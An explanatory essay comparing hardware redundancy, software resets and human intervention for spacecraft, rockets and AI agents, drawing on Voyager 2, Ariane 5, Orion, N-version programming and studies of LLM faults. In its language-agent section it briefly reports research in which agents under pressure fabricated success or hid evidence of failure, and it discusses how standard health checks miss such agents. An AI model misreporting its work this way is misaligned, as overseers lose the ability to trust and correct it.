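# Fault tolerance for autonomous systems in remote or high-stakes settings: hardware redundancy, software resets and human intervention compared

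## What does fault tolerance assume about the thing that fails?

Fault tolerance is the ability of a system to keep working correctly while part of it is broken. It complements fault prevention, which aims to keep defects out, and engineers rely on it where they expect prevention to fall short, as in spacecraft, aircraft, power grids and medical devices. Their three main methods are adding spare hardware, restarting the software and having a person step in. Engineers developed all three for machines that break in fairly well-understood ways. Some newer systems choose their own actions, including programs built on large language models (the text-generating networks behind chatbots). How well the older methods work for these systems depends on what each method assumes about faults.

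### Fault, error and failure

The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error.

On 22 April 2010, science data from Voyager 2, then 13.8 billion kilometres from Earth, began to arrive in a pattern that nobody on the ground could decode. JPL's *Engineers Diagnosing Voyager 2 Data System* (2010) traces the problem to a single bit that had flipped from 0 to 1 in the memory of the onboard computer that formats data for transmission. In this case, the undecodable data was the failure, the wrong bit was the error, and the fault was whatever flipped the bit, which JPL did not name.

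One can always ask for the cause of a cause (why do integrated circuits fail? why do programmers make mistakes?). In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell use "fault" for the cause at which this questioning stops. The stopping point depends on who is asking, so a repair shop and a semiconductor physicist may name different faults for the same event.

An error does not always cause a failure. A flipped bit, for example, has no effect if no program reads it again or if new data overwrites it first. Fault tolerance aims to keep an error in the system's state from disrupting its service, and it has three stages: detecting the error, containing it so that it does not spread, and recovering.

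On Voyager 2, people on the ground carried out all three. The garbled packets revealed the error. By 6 May engineers had switched the spacecraft to a mode that sent only health and status data, which in effect contained the problem. They received a full memory readout on 12 May, found the bit, recreated the effect on a computer at JPL, and sent the command to reset the bit on 19 May. Science data resumed on 23 May, a month after the first bad packets.

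Avižienis and colleagues divide recovery into error handling and fault handling. Error handling removes the wrong state. The system can return to a saved state (rollback), move to a new error-free state (rollforward), or use redundant information it already holds to work out the right value. Fault handling keeps the cause from acting again by diagnosing the faulty component, isolating it, bringing in a spare or giving its work to other components, and recording the new arrangement. Voyager 2 needed only error handling. Lakdawalla (2010) reported, while the diagnosis was still under way, that if the memory cell had failed permanently, engineers would have to send up a program that avoided that location.

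### Three methods and what they take for granted

Muirhead's NASA slides on fault management list "safing, resets, redundancy switching" among the responses to a fault. These correspond closely to the three methods compared here. Safing corresponds to human intervention because it puts a spacecraft into safe mode, a reduced state that preserves it until people can help.

**Hardware redundancy** means carrying more components than the job needs, so that a spare can replace a broken one or several copies can outvote it. In 1834 Dionysius Lardner, writing about Charles Babbage's calculating engine, recommended that separate and independent computers repeat the same computation, and added that the check is stronger if they use different methods. Different methods help because redundancy assumes that *copies fail independently*. A worn-out part in one computer doesn't affect an identical one,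 but a design mistake is present in every identical copy, and a burst of electromagnetic radiation can upset several components at once. When one cause disables several redundant components, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Avižienis and colleagues accept identical copies as protection against physical faults, but call for design diversity, meaning separately designed versions, against design faults that recur reliably.

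**A software reset** discards a program's current state and restarts it from one that engineers trust, either the power-on state or a saved checkpoint. It clears errors that build up over long running, such as leaked memory and unreleased file locks, as well as damage from transient faults, which may vanish when the operation is repeated. Engineers who rely on a reset assume that a good state exists to return to and that the fault will not immediately recreate the error. Deterministic faults violate the second assumption because they return whenever their conditions do.

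**Human intervention** brings in someone who can reason about problems the designers did not foresee. Avižienis and colleagues class repair by an outside party as maintenance, but they count it as fault tolerance if the system is defined to include both the machine and its people. This approach assumes that *a person can understand the problem and act in time*. Voyager 2 met both conditions because the engineers could read the whole memory and reproduce the effect on the ground, and a month without science data put nobody in danger.

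The three methods share a fourth assumption, that *something or somebody can recognise a failure*. A spare takes over, a program restarts or an operator is called only after something has detected that service is wrong. Even voting, which can mask an error without raising an alarm, depends on a test of whether two outputs agree. Avižienis and colleagues separate signalled failures from unsignalled ones, and note that a detector can itself fail by raising a false alarm or by failing to raise a real one. Voyager 2's failure was obvious because the packets made no sense. If the flipped bit had instead belonged to a stored constant that scaled one instrument's readings, the packets would have decoded normally and the wrong numbers might have gone into published papers.

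The problem is harder when a service complies with its written specification but is still unacceptable to the people who use it. The fault is then in the specification, and users may discover it only from the consequences.

Engineers who build for high reliability are expected to write such assumptions down. NASA's *Failure Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems Recommended Best Practices* (2023) lists two kinds of evidence, among others, that the agency needs at design reviews. One is definitions of the fault containment regions, the boundaries within which a fault's effects should stay. The other is a failure hypothesis, which sets out the kinds of failure the design must survive. If the hypothesis is wrong, implementing the design flawlessly does not help. Avižienis and colleagues describe two ways it can be wrong. A component may fail in a way the designers did not assume, or components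 may fail together when the designers assumed they would fail independently. Much of the disagreement about agents is over whether anyone can write a credible failure hypothesis for one.

### Remote settings and high-stakes settings

These two settings often appear in the same sentence, but they put pressure on different assumptions.

A distant machine can't get quick help or repair. In 2010, a radio signal took nearly 13 hours to reach Voyager 2 and nearly 13 more to come back, so an exchange took more than a day. Nobody could replace a part, either. Avižienis and colleagues call a system closed when removing its faults is impractical, and give the hardware of a deep-space probe as an example. But a remote machine can often wait. A spacecraft coasting between planets can sit in safe mode for days and lose little except observations.

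In a high-stakes setting the technician may be standing next door. The trouble is that stopping does harm. A ventilator that switches itself off at the first sign of a fault has protected nobody. Engineers therefore distinguish several ways of failing:

- A *fail-safe* system has, to an acceptable extent, only minor failures, ones whose harm is about as large as the benefit of normal service.
- A *fail-silent* system stops sending output when it detects a fault, so that no wrong output leaves it.
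- A *fail-operational* system keeps delivering the essential service after a fault, because stopping would itself be dangerous.

A system can safely go silent after a fault only if stopping is harmless. A train can brake to a halt, but an aircraft in flight cannot safely stop. Aerospace specifications can combine requirements in sequence, as in "FO/FO/FS", which requires a system to stay operational after each of the first two faults and fail safely after a third. For some systems, the requirement changes during operation. A probe that could wait for weeks on the way to Mars cannot wait or stop during the landing.

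### What changes when the system chooses its own actions

An agent is a system that chooses its own actions towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory and repeats until some condition ends the run. Four features of such systems are relevant to the assumptions above.

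Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, compare agents with the programs that today's operating systems and cloud platforms were built to run. Engineers write those programs to give the same output for the same input, whereas an agent driven by a language model draws its behaviour from a distribution. Two healthy copies of an agent may therefore disagree, so disagreement no longer proves that one of them is faulty. Faults are also harder to diagnose. JPL's engineers confirmed their finding by recreating the effect, but a language model agent may take a different path when it runs again on identical input.

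A wrong decision can look like a normal one. Steinder and Franke imagine an agent that treats "clean up old records" as permission for bulk deletion and calls a deletion tool with a wildcard. No component has broken, and the call is well formed, so nothing in its form marks it as a mistake.

A flight computer's earlier state can be defined precisely as the earlier contents of its memory. An agent's state also includes its conclusions about the world and its plans, and a conclusion may have been wrong long before anything visible happened. Steinder and Franke describe a stale memory record at step 3 that leads to a visible failure at step 18. Restoring a checkpoint from step 10 would also restore the mistake.

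*Actions change the outside world.* An agent sends emails, moves money and deletes records, and returning its program to an earlier state does not undo those actions. This also means that stopping is not always safe. An agent that stops after cancelling a patient's old prescription but before writing the new one has stopped sending output, as a fail-silent design requires, but has left the patient without a prescription.

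These features have different sources. Variable output comes from the model, while acting on the outside world depends on how people deploy a system. Steinder and Franke note that a rule engine or a simple script that acts on the outside world raises the same problem. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether fault tolerance works "for agents" in general, and it helps to consider three kinds of fault tolerance separately.

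A **classical planner** searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal, using human-written rules about what each action does. These planners usually return the same plan for the same input. They represent the world as a list of facts that an engineer can read, save and compare, so most of the older assumptions still hold. The weak point is recognizing a failure, because if the rules describe the world wrongly, a plan that follows from them will pass every check that uses the same rules, and every copy of the planner will produce it.

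A **learned controller** is a control program whose behaviour engineers trained from data, for example a neural network that turns sensor readings into steering commands. After training it is often a fixed function, which makes replay possible, and many learned controllers carry little memory from one moment to the next, so a reset has little to restore. Because the controller has no written rule, an engineer cannot simply look inside it to tell whether a given command was a mistake, which puts the "understand" half of the human assumption in doubt. Identical copies share the same trained parameters and any flaws that came with them.

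A **language agent** uses a large language model to make decisions and call tools, which makes all four assumptions harder to rely on. One apparent advantage over the learned controller is that much of its working state is text that a person can read. How much this helps depends on whether the text is accurate and complete. Steinder and Franke cite research in which capable agents under pressure fabricated success or hid evidence of failure. Designers of a monitoring scheme that relies on an agent's status reports should not assume those reports are true.

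### Which faults turn up in practice

None of this shows that agents mostly fail in new ways. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied faults that developers had reported and fixed in 40 popular Python projects, which they found by searching the code-hosting site GitHub for "AI agents". They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to filter out items that did not concern bugs, which left 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes. From these they drew a sample of 385 faults, stratified by type of project, and two of the researchers classified every fault by hand. They identified 34 fault types in 14 categories, which they arranged in four groups.

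| Group | Faults counted | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 | wrong model settings, miscounted tokens, runs that never end |
| Context and memory | 67 | parsing failures, wrong text encoding, bad timestamps |
| Tools and integration | 62 | malformed tool calls, missing credentials, race conditions |
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | incompatible packages, suppressed exceptions, wrong documentation |

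(The printed counts add up to 370 and not 385, so the raw numbers are safer to use than percentages of the whole.)

Shah and colleagues describe the 155 infrastructure faults as not intrinsic to agent reasoning. They are ordinary software bugs, and many faults in the other groups look ordinary too. Of the 86 reasoning and control faults, 48 occur at the interface between the framework and the model's supplier, where the cause is a changed interface or a wrong setting. One context fault was a project download that broke on Cyrillic filenames. Most symptoms were easy to notice. The most common were data and validation errors (80 cases), runtime errors (68) and unhandled exceptions (45). Only 24 cases involved abnormal agent behaviour, such as repeated steps or lost context, which often occurs without a crash. Half of those 24 resulted from difficulty managing the agent's state.

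This counts against any claim that the old methods have nothing to offer agents, because software engineers have long experience with crashes and rejected inputs. But the study included only faults that developers had resolved, usually by changing the code, and 234 of the 385 came from frameworks, compared with 37 from finished applications. When a model makes a poor judgement mid-task, there is often no line of code for a maintainer to correct. The study is therefore good evidence about the software around the model but much weaker evidence about the model's decisions. One of the 145 developers Shah and colleagues surveyed described the missing cases as ones where the output "looks correct but is logically wrong".

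Standard monitoring is poorly suited to catching those cases. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running cloud software, regularly sends each program a test request called a liveness probe and restarts the program if it gets no healthy reply. For a web service, a healthy reply typically has the status code HTTP 200, which means success. Steinder and Franke argue that such a probe cannot distinguish a correct HTTP 200 response from an incorrect one. Classical failure detectors assume that a component either works or crashes, but an agent with a bad plan keeps answering promptly.

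Steinder and Franke's position paper doesn't measure how often this happens. It also overstates the contrast with conventional software, which has always been able to return a wrong answer with a success code. They write that conventional programs report their status faithfully, but Shah and colleagues found 47 faults in the category that covers failure handling, including a database tool that hid the errors a deletion produced.

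The main difference between a conventional service and a language agent is probably how much engineers can settle beforehand. For a conventional service, they can often specify the right reply to a request and test for it before release, so at run time, checking that the service is running is an acceptable substitute for checking that its replies are correct. A language agent chooses its steps as it goes, based on what it finds, and nobody has a list of correct sequences to compare them with. A useful health check therefore has to examine the proposed action or its effect on the world, and store its records where the agent cannot alter them.

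## Why does duplicating hardware work, and which faults does it miss?

A few ordinary computers running as redundant copies make a very reliable system if they fail independently. Much of that gain disappears if the copies share even a small part of their faults, and both effects are easy to calculate.

### Comparing, voting and check bits

Two computers that do the same calculation can reveal a fault when their answers differ, but the answers don't show which computer is wrong. The pair can still safely stop. In a *self-checking pair*, two processors run the same program on the same inputs, a comparator checks every output, and the pair withholds any output on which they differ. A fault in either processor stops both, so a pair stops about twice as often as a single processor fails. In exchange, a wrong answer gets out only if both processors produce the same wrong output or the comparator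 breaks.

A third copy lets the system carry on without a pause when one unit is faulty. In *triple modular redundancy*, three units do the same work and a voter passes on whatever at least two of them agree on, so one faulty unit has no effect on the result. The voter can be very simple. For each bit, it outputs 1 if two or more of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Memory takes up so much of a chip that three copies of it are expensive, so designers often add a few check bits to each stored word instead. Richard Hamming's seven-bit code shows how this works. Number the positions 1 to 7, and use positions 1, 2 and 4 for check bits and the rest for data. Each check bit makes the count of ones even across its own group of positions:

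- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

If the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail while check 1 passes, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position to correct. An eighth bit, which makes the number of 1s in the whole word even, distinguishes one flip from two. After two flips the total is still even but some of the smaller checks fail, so the memory controller detects the error but cannot repair it. Engineers call this scheme SECDED, for single error correction, double error detection. Three flips can look like one, in which case the controller flips the wrong bit.

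A word with one flipped bit is therefore safe only until another of its bits flips. *Memory scrubbing* deals with this by periodically rewriting memory with correct values, taken from the check bits or a protected master copy.

### The arithmetic of voting

Let R be the probability that one unit works for a whole mission. Assume that units fail independently and that the voter never fails. The trio gives the right answer if all three units work, which has probability R³, or if exactly two do. There are three choices for the unit that fails, and each case has probability R²(1 − R). The total is

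R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

With R = 0.99, a single unit fails in 1 mission out of 100. The formula gives 0.999702 for the trio, so it fails in about 3 missions out of 10,000, or about 34 times less often. A voter that failed once in 1,000 missions would therefore cause more system failures than the three units, which is why the computer on the Saturn rockets had three voters as well as three copies of the logic.

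Three units with majority voting are less reliable than a single unit when each unit is more likely to fail than to work. With R = 0.4, the formula gives 0.48 − 0.128 = 0.352, so the trio works 35% of the time and a single unit 40%. The break-even point is R = 0.5. Even a unit that starts out reliable eventually falls below this point if it runs without repair. If units fail at a constant rate, this happens after about 69% of a unit's average life, and the average life of the trio is only five-sixths that of a single unit. Triple redundancy therefore improves reliability over periods that are short compared with a unit's life, or where something restores the failed copies along the way.

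Voting helps less when the copies share some of their failures. If each unit still has a 1% failure probability, but a tenth of that comes from causes that disable every copy at once, the shared part is 0.001 and voting cannot reduce it. Voting reduces the independent part from 0.009 to about 0.00024. The total failure probability is then about 0.00124, so the improvement drops from 34-fold to 8-fold.

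| Units voting | Failures if all causes are independent | Failures if 10% are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 (34 times better) | 12 in 10,000 (8 times better) |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 (1,000 times better) | 10 in 10,000 (10 times better) |

Adding more identical units does little to protect against failures that all the copies share. If a tenth of a single unit's failures have causes that would disable every copy at once, no number of copies can reduce the failure rate by more than a factor of ten. The 10% is only an illustration. The real share is hard to estimate because designers have usually already removed the common causes they thought of.

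### The computers on Orion

Orion, the capsule that carried the Artemis II crew around the Moon, combines several of these techniques. NASA's *Avionics and Software* describes two vehicle management computers, each containing two flight computer modules. Each module is a self-checking pair of processors, so eight processors run the same flight software at once. If a module's two processors produce different outputs, because of broken hardware or a radiation strike, the module stops all output. It then resets, gets the spacecraft's position and current state from the other modules, and rejoins them, all within 22 seconds.

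If each processor in this design had the reliability of 0.99 used above, a pair would go silent in about 2% of missions, and four independent pairs would all go silent in fewer than 2 missions in ten million. The reset also counters the slow decline that makes unrepaired trios less reliable than single units. In TechRadar's *'We can lose three computers and still ride through'*, Nate Uitenbroek, who leads software integration and verification for Orion, says the spacecraft could lose three modules within 22 seconds and fly safely on the fourth.

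Orion acts on a command from one module instead of having its modules vote. According to Logan Kugler's account, excerpted in *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer*, the spacecraft uses the first module in a priority list that has not gone silent. Lockheed Martin's *Backup Systems are Crucial to a Safe and Successful Orion Mission* says instead that the first command to arrive takes effect. Either rule can work, because any command that leaves a module has already passed a comparison. The rocket beneath the capsule does use voting, according to Hodson's NASA talk *There's A Traitor Among Us*. The talk covers *Byzantine faults*, in which a component sends conflicting or false data to others. Both approaches are meant to stop such a component from misleading the rest.

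Orion also carries backup flight software in case the program that all eight processors share contains a mistake. A separate team developed the backup, which runs on a different computer under a different operating system and can complete critical events such as re-entry without the primary system. Uitenbroek says that NASA made it "intentionally different" so that a mistake in the primary software would not recur in the backup. *Notional 1FT Voting Architecture with Time-Triggered Ethernet* (Loveless, 2016) describes a similar provision for a design with three voting computers that run identical flight software. Beyond the first fault, that design relies on spares and on the crew, for example through an independent backup.

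### Comparison needs identical inputs

Comparing outputs bit by bit works only if two healthy processors always produce the same bits. If each processor reads a pressure sensor for itself and one reads it a millisecond later, the readings differ slightly, the outputs differ in their last digits, and the comparator silences a healthy module. The same can happen if two programs finish in a different order on one processor than on the other.

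Orion's designers prevented these differences from arising. *Avionics System Architecture for NASA Orion Vehicle* (Baggerman, 2010) describes an earlier version of the computers in which every program had its own region of memory and ran in a fixed, repeating time slot, and the network had guaranteed delivery times. In the version that TechRadar describes, the network also distributes a shared clock, and the system isolates and resets any module that misses a deadline.

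A looser comparison, which accepts outputs that are close enough, suits quantities that vary smoothly, such as a valve angle, but not choices. Two healthy processors might estimate an altitude as 1,499.9 and 1,500.1 metres and so disagree on whether the craft has descended to 1,500 metres, where its parachute should open.

Language models normally give varying outputs for the same prompt because they are designed to pick each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Engineers can turn this randomness off. Huang, Di and Li (2026) did so in *Not All Errors Are Equal* by always taking the most probable token, so that they could tell whether a changed answer came from a hardware fault they had injected. The same prompt then gave the same output. Two copies of a model run this way could check each other as Orion's processors do, provided that they also do their arithmetic in the same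 order, since a different order can change the rounding. Random variation in an agent's output is therefore a smaller obstacle to hardware redundancy than mistakes that every copy makes.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its launch sequence. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure its attitude and motion, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other ran in parallel as a standby. The main computer was designed to switch to the standby if the active unit failed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) established what happened from recovered memory, telemetry and simulation.

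A routine in both units converted a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, whose early flight path kept the number small. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, and the number became too large to fit. The conversion raised an error, and the specification required a unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within the next 72-millisecond data cycle.

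The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated the active unit's last output, a diagnostic pattern, as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket tilted more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired.

The routine aligned the sensors before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of an Ariane 4 requirement about interrupted countdowns. Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, to keep the processor's workload under 80%, after reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a wide safety margin. The project partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's trajectory in the unit's specification, so nobody checked that reasoning against it.

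The board attributed the shutdown rule to a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". If a stray particle corrupts one processor, it makes sense to switch that processor off and use its duplicate, but a fault in the program they share makes the same rule switch off both. Here the rule turned off what the board called "two still healthy critical units". A third identical unit would also have shut down, leaving a voter with no valid outputs to compare.

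The Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data. Orion's rule is nearly the opposite, since a module that finds a mismatch must stop sending output. The two rules suit different faults. After a bit flip, an attitude reading may be garbage, and silence is safer as long as a healthy copy exists. On Ariane, the error arose in a routine that the flight no longer needed, and best-effort readings could have kept the rocket under control. A unit cannot easily distinguish these cases when the error occurs. Disagreement between two copies suggests a physical fault in one of them, whereas the same error in both suggests a problem with the program or its inputs. A shutdown rule that takes account of the other copy's condition therefore uses more evidence than one that each unit applies alone.

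*HR-31*, a page of NASA's software handbook, calls this kind of shared software failure the "most insidious failure mode". It recommends dissimilar backups but warns that differences in one respect can hide a shared part in another. For example, several dissimilar systems will all stop if their power cables run through one conduit and something cuts it. Manual control doesn't avoid the fault either if the crew's commands go through the misbehaving software.

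### Bit flips in neural networks

A neural network's learned behaviour is stored in its *weights*, the numbers set by training. If radiation flips a bit in a stored weight, the error affects every later calculation until the weight is rewritten, whereas an error in an *activation*, an intermediate result, usually affects only the calculation in progress. Satellites already run such networks. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ESA's Φ-sat-1, which filtered out cloudy images on board to save transmission capacity. Small satellites often use commodity processors whose memory has no error correction.

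Most bit flips have little effect. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a test of a chip running a spiking neural network (one whose units exchange brief pulses) in a neutron beam far stronger than natural radiation. Researchers counted 492 flipped bits in the chip's weight memory, or one every 46 seconds. But the network used only 3.9% of that memory, so a flip that could affect it came about once every 20 minutes.

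Among the bits in use, the damage from a flip depends heavily on the bit's position in the number. In an 8-bit integer, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1, and flipping the highest changes it by 128. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, simulated flips in small networks with 8-bit weights and found that the highest bit accounted for 55.5% of the damage, the next for 31.6%, and the lower six together for 12.8%. Flips can do more damage in formats with an exponent. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, one flipped exponent bit can turn a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. Huang and colleagues found that particular exponent bits caused most of the damage in language models.

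It would be convenient to know which layers to protect, but the evidence on layers is mixed:

- In image-recognition networks, according to earlier work that *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) summarises, the lower layers, nearest the input, are more fragile than the higher ones.
- Huang and colleagues injected faults into three language models on 13 tasks and found that early blocks of layers partly corrected errors.
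- *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports 5,000 injected faults per model. The output layer was especially vulnerable and the normalisation layers, which rescale values, were robust. In the larger Llama 3.2 models the first layer was markedly more sensitive, whereas most layers of the Qwen3 models had error rates below 5%.

These studies used different models and did not all measure the same thing. The GPU study compared activations inside the model with fault-free values, while Huang and colleagues scored the model's answers to tasks, which a disturbance inside the model may not change. For now, an engineer who wants to protect only the sensitive layers should measure each layer's sensitivity on the model being protected.

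Findings about when a model is most vulnerable may generalise better. Huang and colleagues found that language models were most vulnerable while processing the prompt and producing the first token. A plausible reason is that the model feeds each token back in as input for the next, so an early mistake can spread through the whole answer. They propose producing the first token twice and comparing the results before continuing. This is a self-checking pair that uses the same hardware twice. It would catch a temporary fault in the arithmetic, but it would miss a flipped bit that remained in a stored weight, because both attempts would contain the same error.

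### What selective protection and scrubbing achieve

A whole network can be triplicated. Ma and Bloom cite ECON-T, a radiation-tolerant chip that triplicates both its calculations and its weight storage. They estimate that triplication takes more than three times the area and power, which explains the interest in protection that needs less of both. *Selective hardening* gives triplication or check bits only to the most sensitive parts of a network. Ma and Bloom point to earlier work in which errors in a higher bit often did less damage than errors in a lower bit elsewhere in the network, so here too designers need a measured ranking rather than a rule of protecting the top bit of every weight.

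To test how much check bits help, Ma and Bloom trained networks for six prediction tasks, flipped growing shares of the weight bits, and recorded when the typical error had risen by 5% and by 50%. About a third of the simulated strikes flipped several neighbouring bits at once. Without protection, the networks differed widely in how much corruption they tolerated. The error of a network that predicts the remaining life of jet engines rose by 5% when 2.3% of its weight bits were corrupted, while one that predicts boiling limits in heated tubes reached the same rise at only 0.06%.

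For each method, they calculated how much longer an operator could wait before reloading clean weights:

| Protection | Longer wait at 5% more error | Longer wait at 50% more error |
|---|---|---|
| SECDED check bits | 1.62 times | 1.07 times |
| Ma and Bloom's repair method | 2.04 times | 1.96 times |

Check bits work well when each damaged word has only one flipped bit, but they help very little once many words have several. Frequent scrubbing keeps most damaged words to a single flip, so scrubbing and check bits together protect memory much better than you would expect from the right-hand column.

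The repair method works without spare copies. Training pushes each row of weights towards a smooth pattern, so that a badly corrupted value stands out from the rest of its row, and the software re-estimates it from the values that still fit. This training lowered fault-free accuracy by a median of 0.3%, but by 11.8% on the boiling task. With 1% or less of the bits corrupted, the range in which a well-run system would stay, SECDED left less excess error than the new method. The tests used small networks and simulated flips only in stored weights and biases, not in activations or the temporary copy that the repair software works on. The results support adding the method to cheap hardware that lacks error correction, but give no reason to drop check bits where they are available.

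### Correct arithmetic and sound decisions

Suppose a lander uses a neural network to choose a landing site, and the network mistakes a shadowed slope for level ground. Engineers could run the network on three radiation-hardened processors with scrubbed memory and a triplicated voter. Every component would work as designed, but all three copies would receive the same image, apply the same weights and choose the same slope, so the voter would find no disagreement.

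Replication protects the computation of a decision, but whether the decision is sound depends on the weights, the training data and the task the designers set. Like Ariane 5's trajectory in 1996, the shadow is an input outside the conditions the designers prepared the software for, and it reaches every copy at once. The shared fraction from the earlier calculation is therefore close to 100% for this kind of mistake, and voting brings almost no improvement. Copies could disagree about the slope only if they reached their answers in different ways, and how much differently built models actually differ is a separate empirical question.

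Hardware redundancy is still worth having in an AI system. A flipped exponent bit can ruin a decision that would otherwise have been sound, and without protection it may leave no trace. Protection also helps investigators narrow down the cause of an accident. If the lander's three processors agreed and their memory checks passed, investigators can largely set aside radiation and start with the network and the image.

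## Do several AI agents that vote protect against each other's mistakes?

Identical copies of a program make the same mistakes, so one remedy is to write the program more than once. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote among the N versions. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the proposal dates from 1978, and its cost kept it mostly within safety-critical engineering, since N versions cost about N times as much to write as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and the idea has returned in two forms, with models writing several versions of a program or several agents voting on an answer or action. Both depend on whether the separate versions or agents fail independently.

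### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) directly tested the assumption named in their title, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked alone from the same specification. An earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities from it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

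Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs.

One shared mistake occurred in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot one of these two cases. Four other programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives a different result at limited precision. Studying at the same university doesn't explain the overlap, because the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved versions from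 both universities.

They thought the most likely cause was that some parts of the problem are harder than the rest. Let q be the probability that a newly written version fails on a given input. Two versions written independently both fail on that input with probability q². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average q plus the variance of q. The usual formula for independent failures leaves out the variance, so it is correct only if every input is equally hard.

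Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all versions would fail on any given hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on average on 1 input in 200. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 input in 40,000, but here they do so on 1 in 400. A vote among three versions is wrong on half of the hard inputs, the same as a single version, so adding two versions does not reduce the failure rate. If more than half of all versions would fail on each hard input, voting makes the system worse.

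The 1986 programs were well short of that extreme. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single version had an average failure rate of 0.0007, while three versions that vote had a rate of 0.00004, about 17 times lower. Voting was therefore well worth having, but if the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.000001, some 40 times lower still.

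Knight and Leveson were replying to Algirdas Avižienis, the first author of the fault taxonomy used earlier, and several of his former students, who had blamed the result on a casual development process and classroom programmers. They answered that their versions failed less often than the critics' own, in the experiments for which the critics had published failure rates. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 versions, whose team included one of the critics and which likewise found that failures were not independent. A more disciplined process might still reduce the overlap in failures, but nobody had measured such an effect. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems require.

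### Programs written by language models

Separate human teams at least have different teachers and habits. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models differ from each other in a comparable way. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, using three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination produced five programs per problem. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as a real project would, and ran the rest through about 30 more tests per problem.

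A vote can look reliable merely because its members are reliable. To separate the two, Nogueira and colleagues define *redundancy effectiveness*:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability the vote would have if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

A value of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would have if errors were independent, and 0 means that it did not help. Here "reliable" means passing every test for a problem.

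Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. Effectiveness was 0.43 and 0.44. Together these figures imply that five independent programs would have reached about 0.95. (The comparisons are safer to use than the absolute levels. By the study's own counts, about 68% of the admitted programs passed every test, which fits poorly with an average of 0.88.)

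The next table shows which kind of variety helped.

| What the versions share or vary | Three versions, shared | Three versions, varied | Five versions, shared | Five versions, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Asking one model five times achieves about a quarter of the possible gain. Adding other models raises that share considerably, but rewording the request hardly changes it. The common design in which one model plays several "roles" that differ only in their instructions should therefore add little over asking that model repeatedly, at least when the votes concern code.

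No combination beat the strongest single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 alone, and the best pairing, which mixed its programs with GPT-4.1-mini's, reached 0.97. A team with access to one clearly better model can therefore lose reliability by giving weaker models a vote.

Overlap increased on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. As in 1986, difficulty was concentrated in a few places. Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different symptoms often had the same cause. On a problem about connected values in a grid, 34 faulty programs showed 16 distinct patterns of failure, but most contained the same mistake. They used overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored how the values were arranged. The test results alone would have made these programs seem more different than they were.

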